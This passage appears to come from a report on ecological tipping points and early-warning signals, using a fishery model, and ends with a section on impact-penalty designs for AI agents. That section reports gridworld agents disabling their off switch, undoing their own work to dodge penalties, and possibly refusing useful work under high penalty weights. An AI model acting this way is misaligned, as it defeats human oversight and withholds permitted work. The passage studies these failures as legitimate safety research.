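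Few of these shifts look like fishing pushing a stock over a threshold. Vert-pre and colleagues counted 160 increases and 154 declines, and Pélissié and colleagues counted 39 increases and 42 declines, whereas declines should outnumber increases if fishing were usually the cause. Abrupt declines were more likely where the sea had been warming faster, but the main analysis found no link between them and how heavily people fished. Pélissié and colleagues also distinguish these shifts from regime shifts in a whole ecosystem. Of the 42 stocks that declined abruptly, 11 collapsed afterwards.

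### What would count as evidence of two regimes

A sudden drop can have at least two explanations, and the records can look identical in both cases. The ecosystem may have only one regime and be following a sudden change in its surroundings, as a pond freezes when the weather turns cold. Or it may have two regimes and have moved from one to the other while its surroundings changed only slightly.

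According to *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026), the most direct test for such states is to start populations at different sizes under the same conditions and see whether they settle into different lasting states. To test for hysteresis, researchers have to change a condition and keep it changed until the system shifts, then reverse the change and see whether the system returns by a different path. A short disturbance is less informative because it leaves the underlying conditions as they were.

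Hardly anyone can do this to a whole forest or fishery, so ecologists often compare many places at one moment instead. Satellite images of tropical regions with intermediate rainfall show many places with open savanna and many with closed forest, but few in between. Fire is one possible explanation, as it is for grass and shrubs on grazing land, because dense forest shades out the grass that fire needs to spread. Critics reply that differences in the environment could produce the same pattern. The comparison also assumes that each place has had time to settle, which Paige and colleagues consider unlikely for coral reefs.

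*Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists five requirements for a regime shift: an abrupt shift, a reinforcing feedback, a gradual change in the cause, two clusters of states, and hysteresis. Spain's Lake Sanabria meets some of them, but the second cluster is only beginning to form, and testing for hysteresis would take a longer record with several wet and dry periods. Hysteresis hasn't been shown for the northern cod either, because their old conditions have never returned.

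Some thresholds have numerical estimates. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, report that forest gives way to savanna at about 1,500 millimeters of rain a year, while savanna turns back into forest only at about 2,000. Hysteresis predicts such a gap. They also report that many fish die when oxygen in coastal water falls below 2 milliliters per liter. This figure is useful to a manager, but it is a limit on what fish can tolerate and does not by itself establish two regimes. *Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization* cites evidence of abrupt shifts in about half of drylands worldwide, so sudden change is hard to treat as rare, whatever its cause.

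### What "tipping point" means

Some of the disagreement about how common thresholds are comes from differing definitions. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* traces "tipping point" to studies of abrupt social change, where it described small disturbances with disproportionately large results. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) define it similarly broadly, as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can greatly change its properties. Many scientists also require the change to be abrupt and hard to reverse. The review finds that several mathematical mechanisms fit this description, including the disappearance of a stable state, which was the term's original meaning.

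Rocha and colleagues note that mathematicians distinguish a tipping point from a threshold, although many people use the words interchangeably. By the mathematicians' definitions, the tipping point in the fishery with a fixed quota is the habitat capacity of 90, at which the stable stock disappears. The threshold is the ridge, the stock of 34.2 below which the fish decline.

Stricter definitions produce fewer cases. Hessen (2024), in *Reply on RC1*, explains that a study of lakes followed the *Global Tipping Points* report in requiring both self-reinforcing feedbacks and evidence of hysteresis. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* classified changes in nine closely monitored lakes and found that many accepted regime shifts were not critical transitions (jumps between alternative stable states). A fish stock whose productivity drops within a year or two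 may therefore count as tipped in one study but not in another.

### Three routes to a shift

The first route is slow drift past a threshold, as when the fishery's habitat capacity falls from 100 to 90. The second is a shock, such as a disease. At a capacity of 100, the disease would have to kill 48 percent of the fish to push the stock over the ridge, but at a capacity of 92, 26 percent would be enough. Drift therefore reduces the size of the shock needed. A run of smaller random disturbances can also have the same effect as one large shock.

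The third route is change that is too fast for the system to follow, even if the system could live with the final conditions. Suppose that the climate a forest needs is moving north at v kilometers a year, and that the forest lags y kilometers behind. A small lag opens up new ground for seedlings, but a large one leaves few healthy trees to produce seed. A simple equation for the lag is

dy/dt = v − 0.1y(1 − y/40)

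The last term is the speed at which the forest spreads, at most 1 kilometer a year. If the climate moves 100 kilometers in 200 years, the lag settles at about 6 kilometers and the forest survives. If it moves the same distance in 50 years, the lag reaches 40 kilometers after about 31 years, and the forest can no longer catch up. No single position of the climate is fatal, so a manager looking only for a dangerous level would not find one.

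Hastings and colleagues emphasize that real cases usually combine several mechanisms. Willcock, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*, explored such combinations in computer models of a lagoon fishery in India, the people of Easter Island, a dying forest, and phosphorus in a lake. In each model, one main stress grows until the system abruptly changes. The researchers then added further stresses, random fluctuations in the main stress, or both.

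The typical collapse came 38 percent sooner in the lagoon, 54 percent in the lake, 61 percent in the forest and 81 percent on Easter Island when strong extra stresses were combined with strong fluctuations and the main stress grew fairly slowly. In the lagoon, it came in 2035 instead of 2047. Extra stresses alone also lowered the level at which the main stress became dangerous. The lake was stable up to a main stress of 0.348 on the researchers' scale, but two moderate extra stresses reduced that limit to 0.270. A safety margin calculated for one stress can therefore be an overestimate when there are others.

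These models cannot show how common collapses are, because Willcock and colleagues chose models that already contained them. The lagoon model produced the smallest effect. It is the most complex of the four and has been checked against historical data, so its 38 percent may be a better guide than 81 percent. Willcock and colleagues avoid the term "tipping point" and describe abrupt changes that society would perceive as a collapse, without claiming that the system has moved to a second stable state.

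### Damage without a threshold

The evidence does not justify assuming that every slow variable has a threshold, or that a particular one has none. An optimizing agent can do harm either way. Without a threshold, the output tends to fall as the slow variable deteriorates, so the damage shows earlier, and the system recovers when the old conditions return, though this may take a very long time. Eroded topsoil, for example, can stay thin for centuries even without a second regime.

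Gradual damage is also easy to overlook. If harvests vary by about 10 percent from year to year, a decline of 1 percent a year takes roughly 17 years to detect statistically, and by then the harvest has fallen by about 16 percent. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may miss small changes that add up and come to accept a poorer ecosystem as healthy.

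Managers can also create thresholds, as the fixed quota did in the fishery, and even a complete survey of natural thresholds would leave these out. Experiments that apply a set amount of pressure and measure the response are poor evidence about them. An agent that must deliver a fixed output, and can draw down a reserve to do so, may face a sudden collapse in a system that would otherwise have declined gradually.

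## Can a coming regime shift be detected in time?

People seldom know where a threshold lies until a system has crossed it. But some systems behave differently as they approach a threshold, and ecologists have tried to use these changes as warnings. An early-warning signal is a statistical change in a series of measurements, such as rising variance, that theory predicts before certain regime shifts. If such signals were reliable, a manager could detect a shrinking safety margin without having a model of the system or even knowing which slow variable was responsible.

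### Critical slowing down

As a system approaches certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. If we picture the system as a ball resting in a valley, the valley floor flattens before the valley disappears, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

In the fishery with a fixed quota, a small gap between the actual stock and the stable stock closes at the rate

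α = r√(1 − 4H/(rK))

With r = 0.4 and a catch of 9, the recovery rate α is 0.4√(1 − 90/K), where K is the habitat capacity. The return time, 1/α, is the number of years a small gap between the stock and its equilibrium takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. When K is 100, α is 0.126 and the return time is 7.9 years. As K falls toward 90, α falls toward zero, and at that threshold the stock no longer recovers even from a small loss.

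Slower recovery makes the stock's yearly values more correlated and more variable. Suppose good and bad years for young fish push the stock up and down at random. If the stock recovers slowly, most of last year's push remains this year, so successive values are more alike. The correlation between one year's stock and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−α). New pushes also arrive before the old ones have faded, so they accumulate, and the variance of the stock is proportional to 1/α.

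| Capacity K | Years left until the threshold | Return time in years | Year-to-year correlation | Variance, compared with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 7.9 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 91 | 5 | 23.8 | 0.96 | 3.0 |

In principle, these numbers can be used to predict when the threshold will be crossed. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that near a threshold of this type, α² falls linearly to zero if the slow variable changes steadily. Someone who knew the exact return times in years 0 and 25 could draw a line through the two values of α² and, without measuring the seabed, predict a crossing in year 53, three years after the actual one.

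### How long a record has to be

Nobody knows the exact return times, though, and they are hard to estimate from a yearly survey. An estimate of a correlation φ from n observations has a standard error, meaning the typical size of its chance error, of about √((1 − φ²)/n). With fifty yearly observations, that is 0.067 at a capacity of 100, where φ is 0.88, and 0.040 at a capacity of 91, where φ is 0.96. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.08, which is as large as the change a manager hopes to detect, so chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

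Doubling the precision would take 200 observations under each condition. The approach to the threshold lasts only 50 years, so a single 50-year record would have to cover both the "before" and "after" conditions. The government's survey of northern cod produced 12 yearly results between 1981 and 1992. With 12 observations, the standard error at a correlation of 0.88 would be about 0.14.

Even a threefold rise in variance would be hard to detect in a fifty-year record, which contains only about six return times at a capacity of 100 and two at 91. For estimating the variance, the record provides roughly that many independent observations. Surveying the fish every week would not help much, because successive weeks would be almost identical, so the record has to be long compared with the return time.

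All of this also assumes that the stock keeps up with its declining habitat. In the worked example it lags behind, so it stays above its stable size and recovers from disturbances more quickly. When the fishery crosses the threshold in year 50, its return time is still 13 years and its year-to-year correlation is 0.93 instead of 1. The stock stops tending to recover only around year 78, ten years before the last date at which repairing the seabed would save the fishery under the same quota. A perfect record would therefore give a late but usable warning, though a real one would probably be too noisy.

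Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions under which the method should work. The system must drift slowly and in a consistent direction through a threshold where a stable state becomes unstable. Random shocks must be small and simple in form, and good data must be plentiful. When a condition fails, the method can miss a real shift or raise a false alarm, and it is often unclear how to check whether the conditions hold.

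### Warnings in the laboratory

Experiments have mostly used organisms that multiply within days, so even a short record contains many return times. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually reduced the food of some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept others on a constant supply. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching transition as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, ahead. Without the populations on a constant supply for comparison, the researchers had trouble separating the effect of the declining food from changes already under way when the decline began.

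The water fleas probably had no second regime, however. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, point out that the population probably dwindled to nothing without a catastrophic jump. To test the theory on a real jump, they used baker's yeast. Yeast cells digest table sugar outside the cell and share the product, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which has the same effect as a death rate. When they kept between one part in 500 and one part in 1,600, large populations survived while small ones died out. At higher dilutions, every population collapsed. The researchers thus located the threshold by experiment, whereas earlier studies had inferred it from a model.

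Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 populations at each dilution for five days. As the dilution approached the threshold, fluctuations relative to the average density grew more than fourfold, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. The increase in variation began at a dilution of around 1,000, well short of the threshold. Populations at low dilutions recovered from a one-day dose of salt, while those at high dilutions died out, which confirmed the loss of resilience. The skewness, or lopsidedness, of the fluctuations did not grow, although such growth had also been proposed as a signal.

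This is strong evidence that critical slowing down happens in living populations. Detecting it elsewhere is likely to be harder, because managers of a fishery, for example, don't have 46 replicates under constant conditions to compare.

Some newer experiments look for warnings in the organisms themselves instead of in population statistics. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (2025), Cerini, Jackson and colleagues gradually poisoned populations of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, while an automated system recorded individuals. Theory suggested that behavior should change first, then body shape, then numbers. The populations changed in that order, and the changes included slower movement. Northern cod showed a comparable change in the 1980s, when they matured at younger ages.

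### Warnings in whole lakes

Lakes allow the same kind of test on an entire ecosystem. The first large test, described by Carpenter (2011), used two neighboring lakes in Michigan. Starting in 2008, the researchers added largemouth bass to one of them in stages. Bass eat the small fish that eat water fleas, so adding enough bass should shift the lake to a different food web with larger water fleas. Algae in that lake fluctuated strongly in 2009 and the first half of 2010, then settled by late summer 2010 to a level similar to that in the untouched lake. The statistical signals appeared more than a year before the new food web was fully in place.

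That is a qualified success, because the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganizing. A manager would want to know how far ahead of the shift's start a warning comes, and whether there is still time to prevent the shift.

Michael Pace and colleagues tested this in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017). They fertilized one lake to produce a bloom of cyanobacteria, the microbes often called blue-green algae, and decided in advance what indicator levels would make them stop. According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), the team added nutrients daily from June 1, 2015 and stopped on June 29, when the signals appeared. Algal pigments then fell quickly, and the lake came to resemble an unfertilized one nearby. A third lake, which the team kept fertilizing, had a large bloom. The University of Virginia quotes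 Pace as saying the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The experiment used only one lake for each treatment, so some of the difference could be due to the lakes themselves. Cutting off the nutrients would have helped even without a warning, so the experiment mainly shows that the warning came early enough to act on. There was enough time partly because the researchers could stop adding nutrients in a day and the algae responded within days. No such quick remedy would have been available after the same signal in Lake Mendota, where the phosphorus comes from the soil. Pace and colleagues consider it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

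The data were also far richer than what most managers have. Automatic sensors measured the algae every five minutes for 119 days, producing about 34,000 readings. Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation changed in much the same way when they analyzed the data over longer intervals. Less frequent measurements might therefore be enough if they cover a long enough period.

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* reports on six fertilizations, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator rose before the peak in every case, between 1 and 57 days before the bloom. A day's notice is too short for most purposes. Counting any one indicator's rise as a warning also makes the result look better than it is, because watching more indicators makes it more likely that one will rise by chance. If eight unrelated indicators each had a 5 percent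 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34 percent.

### Long field records

Most managers would have to rely on routine monitoring, without a matching lake for comparison. Gsell (2016) observed that nobody had yet assessed how generally the indicators worked on long-term monitoring data from lakes and other waters. Gsell's team examined several aquatic ecosystems that had changed abruptly and found that the indicators rose before some of the changes but not others. In the same year, Sarah Burthe and colleagues tested variance and autocorrelation on more than a hundred long records of freshwater and marine species, and found that the two indicators did not consistently rise before abrupt changes.

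The indicators may have done poorly in these tests because many of the abrupt changes did not involve the kind of threshold the theory describes. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues therefore first sorted plankton records from nine lakes by whether they showed signs of two regimes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, they tested the indicators on 44 series that were approaching a shift between regimes and 242 that were not. For each indicator, they used the method of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave the best results on the lakes that did shift.

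Most indicators did no better than chance. The best approach combined data from several species and updated its calculation with each new observation. It was right 59 percent of the time with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but the uncertainty was large enough that its true success rate could have been 50 percent. The classic approach, which looks for a trend in one species within a moving time window, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data.

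The lakes were a demanding test. Half of the records covered 17 years or less before the shift, and O'Brien's group calls its sorting of the lakes a "best guess." A single species may also change little during a shift that affects the whole lake. But managers would face these difficulties too, and they would not know which way of cleaning the data worked best.

More recent studies report similar failures in other systems. Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, found no useful warning even in a controlled experiment. They also note that in many of the reported successes with epidemics, researchers found the signal after they knew an epidemic had occurred. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reaches a negative conclusion about honey bee colony collapse.

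### Shifts without warnings and warnings without shifts

Critical slowing down is expected when a system drifts slowly toward a threshold. It need not precede a shift caused by shocks or by change too fast for the system to follow, so some collapses should show no slowing down beforehand, even in perfect data.

A system can also drift slowly toward a threshold without giving warning signals. In 2010 Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed that ecological models with complicated internal dynamics, such as chaotic swings, can shift abruptly without the usual signals. In 2013 Maarten Boerlijst and colleagues found that this can happen even in fairly simple models of predators and prey. In a system of several variables, only one particular combination of them recovers more slowly from shocks near the threshold. The signals can be absent if random shocks do not disturb that combination, or if people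 measure a variable that plays little part in it. For example, approaching a threshold that involves the balance between young and adult fish might not affect fluctuations in their total number.

Warning signals can also appear when no regime shift is coming. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013 that the same signals also precede smooth, reversible transitions, as they probably did in the water fleas. Changes in the environment can also raise the correlation. If warm and cold years begin to come in longer runs, a fish stock will vary more slowly with them even though it is as resilient as before. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that an indicator can show a statistically significant upward trend for reasons unrelated to critical slowing down. To guard against this, researchers generate artificial series that resemble the real one but contain no loss of resilience, and check how often those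 show an equally strong trend. The result depends on how they build the artificial series.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings calculated these two kinds of error in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). Common indicators can have high error rates even under favorable assumptions. An indicator based on a fitted model of the system did better, but part of the original appeal of early warning indicators was that they needed no model.

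"Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy" (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) identified a bias in studies of past collapses. It simulated populations that were not drifting toward a threshold but occasionally collapsed by chance, and kept only the runs that ended in collapse. A population that collapses by chance has usually been moving in one direction for a while, which raises its variance and autocorrelation. These warning signals were therefore common in the selected runs, even though the populations had not been approaching a threshold. Testing an indicator only on famous collapses introduces the same bias. Such a test can show that most collapses were preceded by a warning, but a manager needs to know how often a warning is followed by a collapse.

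When random shocks are large, a system may jump back and forth between two regimes before it settles in the worse one. This is called flickering, and Tilman, Krueger and colleagues (2024) discuss it as a warning signal in *Maintaining human wellbeing as socio-environmental systems undergo regime shifts*. Flickering is easier to see than a small change in correlation, but it arrives late. In their model of people who depend on a harvested resource, flickering sharply reduces well-being when people adapt slowly, because they keep adjusting to a regime that has just ended. Tilman and colleagues conclude that investing in people's ability to adapt, or changing how they live, could do more good if it happens before flickering begins.

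### Machine-learning detectors

Variance and autocorrelation reduce a record to two numbers, so a neural network might pick up patterns that they miss. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on hundreds of thousands of simulated series, some approaching thresholds of several kinds and others approaching none. On test cases from ecology, climate and other fields, it generally detected more real transitions than the older indicators, with fewer false alarms. It could also suggest which kind of threshold was coming.

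O'Brien's group tried a similar detector, EWSNet, on the plankton records. In its basic form, it detected 92 percent of the approaching transitions in monthly data and 88 percent in yearly data. But it raised false alarms for 80 percent of the series with no transition in monthly data and 94 percent in yearly data. In a collection with 44 shifting series for every 242 others, only about 15 percent of its yearly alarms would be correct, which is no better than picking series at random.

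Putting the training data on a common scale reversed the problem. False alarms dropped to 23 percent in monthly data and 3 percent in yearly data, but the detector then recognized only 12 and 8 percent of the real transitions. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a score called informedness, which allows for both kinds of error:

informedness = share of transitions detected − share of false alarms

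A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0. The basic version of EWSNet scored 0.12 on monthly data and −0.06 on yearly data, and the scaled version scored −0.11 and 0.05. Neither did appreciably better than guessing. The developers of EWSNet recommend adjusting it to data from the system being studied, but O'Brien's group did not, because they wanted to test it as a general tool. They ask whether a manager who knows enough about a lake to generate suitable training data might learn more by modeling the lake directly.

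O'Brien's group also suggests that a detector with many false alarms could still be useful if missing a shift is much worse than acting needlessly. This is true up to a point, but a detector that raises an alarm for 94 percent of healthy systems is hardly different from a rule to take precautions everywhere. Du Plessis and colleagues observe that nobody needs a warning before taking a precaution that has no downside. Warnings are useful when precautions have serious downsides, which is also when false alarms do the most damage to people's trust.

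Newer detectors cover more kinds of transition. *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (2024), by Yu Huang and colleagues, deals with shifts caused by rapid change, for which critical slowing down is a poor guide. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies deep learning to flickering. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) uses models that adapt to new examples without retraining. Du Plessis and colleagues report that a model of this type, trained only on slow drift, predicted shifts caused by rapid change or by noise reasonably well. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses a simpler method based on variance, one of the oldest indicators.

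In their October 2026 review, Du Plessis and colleagues consider deep-learning detectors very good at giving early warnings, sometimes earlier than critical slowing down allows. But they find that the detectors are still prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Some detectors output a probability of 1 long before a shift, and Du Plessis and colleagues find it unclear how to interpret that probability when people could still change the pressure on the system. They prefer forecasts for a fixed period, such as the next twenty years, because people can check them against what happens.

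Suitable training data is especially hard to find for slow variables. A detector can learn from thousands of simulated collapses, but few real records of groundwater or soil cover several centuries. A better algorithm also cannot recover information that a short record never contained. If fifty years of data cover only two return times, a network is limited by the same lack of data as a manager's own calculations, unless its training happens to match the system closely.

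### When a controller removes the fluctuations

Early-warning signals depend on fluctuations, which many managers and machines exist to suppress. Suppose the fishery gets a hatchery. Each year, the hatchery releases enough fish to make up 20 percent of any shortfall below the stable stock size, and boats take 20 percent of any surplus above it. The recovery rate then rises from α to α + 0.2.

| | Without the hatchery | With the hatchery |
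|---|---|---|
| Return time at K = 100 | 7.9 years | 3.1 years |
| Return time at K = 91 | 23.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Change in year-to-year correlation | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Rise in variance | 202 percent | 35 percent |

So the controller hides most of the rise in variance, but some of the signal remains. The change in correlation is only slightly smaller than without the controller, but it is harder to detect because weaker correlations are harder to measure precisely. With fifty observations in each record, the change falls from about one standard error to about half of one.

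The weaker signal is partly correct, since the fishery does recover faster while the hatchery works. But the hatchery could fail, as most of the pumps at Pyramid Creek did in the 2022 flood. If that happened at a capacity of 91, the return time would jump from about 4 years to about 24. An analyst who knew exactly how strongly the hatchery responds could subtract its contribution, but the estimated recovery rate without it would be 0.04, with a standard error of 0.10.

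None of the experiments with water fleas, yeast or lakes included a controller of this kind, so their successes are not evidence that the signals would still work with one. Du Plessis and colleagues recognize that intervention can interfere with a warning system. They cite later work by Dai's group on systems under several opposing pressures, where the usual signals can fail. They infer that a policy might make a system look more stable by one measure while shrinking its valley, which would leave the standard indicators uninformative or misleading. In a related case, the simulated managers brought collapse closer by smoothing short-term variation.

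Steadying one quantity usually moves the fluctuations into another, as the fixed quota moves them from the catch into the stock. A hatchery that kept the stock constant would move them into the number of fish it released. To hold the stock at 65.8 with a catch of 9, it would need to add nothing on average at a capacity of 100, about 900 tonnes a year at 95, and about 1,700 tonnes a year at 91. The catch and the stock would show no change, but the hatchery's records would show releases rising steadily as capacity fell, which is much easier to detect than a change in correlation from 0.88 to 0.96.

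## Would impact measures for AI agents notice slow erosion?

An early-warning signal helps only if somebody is watching for it. An impact measure is instead part of the agent's own objective, and penalizes the agent for changing the world. Researchers designed these penalties mostly for sudden damage, such as a broken vase, but the seabed in the fishery model loses only 0.2 of its 100 units of capacity a year, and the catch doesn't fail for a century.

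Most impact measures have the same form. At each step, the agent receives

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for its task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Designers choose the baseline and the measure separately, and both choices affect whether slow damage shows.

### What to compare the world with

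The simplest baseline is the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows its drawback with a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. An agent penalized for departing from the starting state may take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

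The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

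*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove an agent's incentive to undo its own changes. The baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in the latest step, taking all earlier steps as given. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the step when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

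An impact measure that compares only a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, nothing the agent does can prevent it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent stops acting now. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and penalizes the difference between them.

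### How to measure the difference

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x, y) = γ^N

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that lowers the value of anything that takes longer. If chance plays a part, R is the best average the agent can achieve. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

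d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state y. Taking the maximum with zero keeps gains from canceling losses. If γ is 1, the length of the route doesn't matter, so only irreversible changes are penalized.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but should remain able to achieve. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward for taking action a is

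R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is now the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars make gains cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so.

The future-tasks approach comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do whatever people might ask of it next:

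bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(N_i, N_i′)

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. N_i is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and N_i′ is the number from the inaction baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of N_i and N_i′, the agent gets no reward for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway, so it has no reason to take the sushi. In a world without chance events, the formula gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

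Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem such penalties solve. In their account, the agent starts with an uncertain objective and learns the true one later. If the chance of learning it is p at every step, they prove that until then the agent does best to maximize

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the reward for state s, averaged over all the objectives people might turn out to have. V̄(s) is the most the agent could still achieve from s under each of those objectives, averaged in the same way. Avoiding side effects is then a way of keeping V̄ high until the true objective arrives.

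### What the early experiments found

The researchers tested these ideas mainly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. An older method penalized agents for making the baseline state unreachable. It did not help because both routes did this and received the same penalty. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the longer route. Both measures did well across the 2018 tests when combined with the stepwise baseline.

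The 2019 experiments tested agents in five gridworlds. The agent using attainable utility preservation with rollouts passed all five tests. The agent using relative reachability with its original inaction baseline passed three, failing the offsetting test and disabling its off switch. Without rollouts, the attainable utility preservation agent also disabled its off switch, because comparing one step captured too little of the effect. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behavior.

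In the 2020 tests, an exact version of the future-tasks method avoided all side effects in a puzzle with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode in the larger puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its task.

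The 2022 study tested whether a cautious agent is better prepared for a new objective. It changed the objective at step 10 and tried 1,000 random replacements. In the gridworld with the box, the cautious agent beat an ordinary one on 78 percent of the replacements. In another gridworld, where the side effect was bumping into a person, it beat the ordinary agent on only 49 percent.

Episodes in several of these experiments lasted 20 steps, so the results provide little evidence about damage that builds up over decades. The gridworld results are published findings about trained agents, but the fishery figures below are hand calculations using the same formulas.

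### A small charge every year

Suppose an agent runs the fishery, each step is a year, and doing nothing means leaving the boats in port. The capacity that fishing destroys never grows back. If we divide capacity into 500 levels of 0.2, the first year's fishing makes one level unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/500, or 0.002. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty stays at 0.002 each year through the year when the fishery crosses its threshold.

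The threshold doesn't affect the penalty because it comes from the fixed quota. Relative reachability assumes that the agent takes the best route to each state, and the agent could always stop fishing for a while and let the stock regrow. Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness, since it assumes that the agent would pursue each auxiliary goal as well as possible. Neither measure accounts for the agent's plan to keep landing 9 a year. By contrast, if a lake has a threshold of its own and cannot easily be cleared once it turns murky, an agent whose model includes phosphorus recycling would face a much larger penalty for the step that tips it.

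A charge of 0.002 may be too small to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent could switch to gear that spares the seabed but lands 8 instead of 9. With the stepwise baseline, it would switch only if β were above 500. At that weight, the charge for any action that closed off 2 percent of the world's possible states would exceed a whole year's catch, so the agent might refuse a lot of useful work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a good weight can be hard to find. Designers who start with a high weight and lower it step by step may jump straight from one at which the agent does nothing to one at which it can do damage.

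The penalty is far smaller if the seabed can recover. Suppose it regrows by 0.2 a year when nobody fishes, so that a year of damage takes a year to undo. With γ at 0.99, the first year's penalty is (1 − 0.99)/500, or 0.00002. With γ at 1, it is zero, and would still be zero if recovery took 500 years. At that setting, there would also be no penalty for surplus phosphorus in farm soil, which might take centuries to run down.

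The penalty in attainable utility preservation depends on the auxiliary goals, and with random goals it can be very insensitive to slow damage. Suppose each goal gives every capacity level a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that the time needed to move between levels doesn't matter. The best score among n reachable levels averages n/(n + 1). After 50 years of irreversible damage, n falls from 500 to 450, and the average best score falls from 0.9980 to 0.9978. The agent has destroyed a tenth of the capacity but is only 0.02 percent worse at its auxiliary goals, because one of the remaining levels nearly always scores almost as well as the best one lost.

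The auxiliary goals don't have to be random. If the auxiliary goal is to keep capacity as high as possible, a year's damage lowers the attainable value by about 0.2 percent and 50 years' damage lowers it by 10 percent. Turner and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019 for a factory robot. Its auxiliary goals would come from earlier training in tasks such as cleaning and handling vases, which would make it sensitive to anything that affected those tasks. But a designer has to know that the seabed matters before choosing a goal that depends on it, and a designer who knows that could also limit the damage directly.

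The formula also uses absolute values, so an agent that repaired 0.2 units of seabed would receive about the same penalty as one that destroyed them. Designers could penalize only losses, but in the 2019 experiments the agent with that version of the penalty disabled its off switch.

### When the seabed is missing from the model

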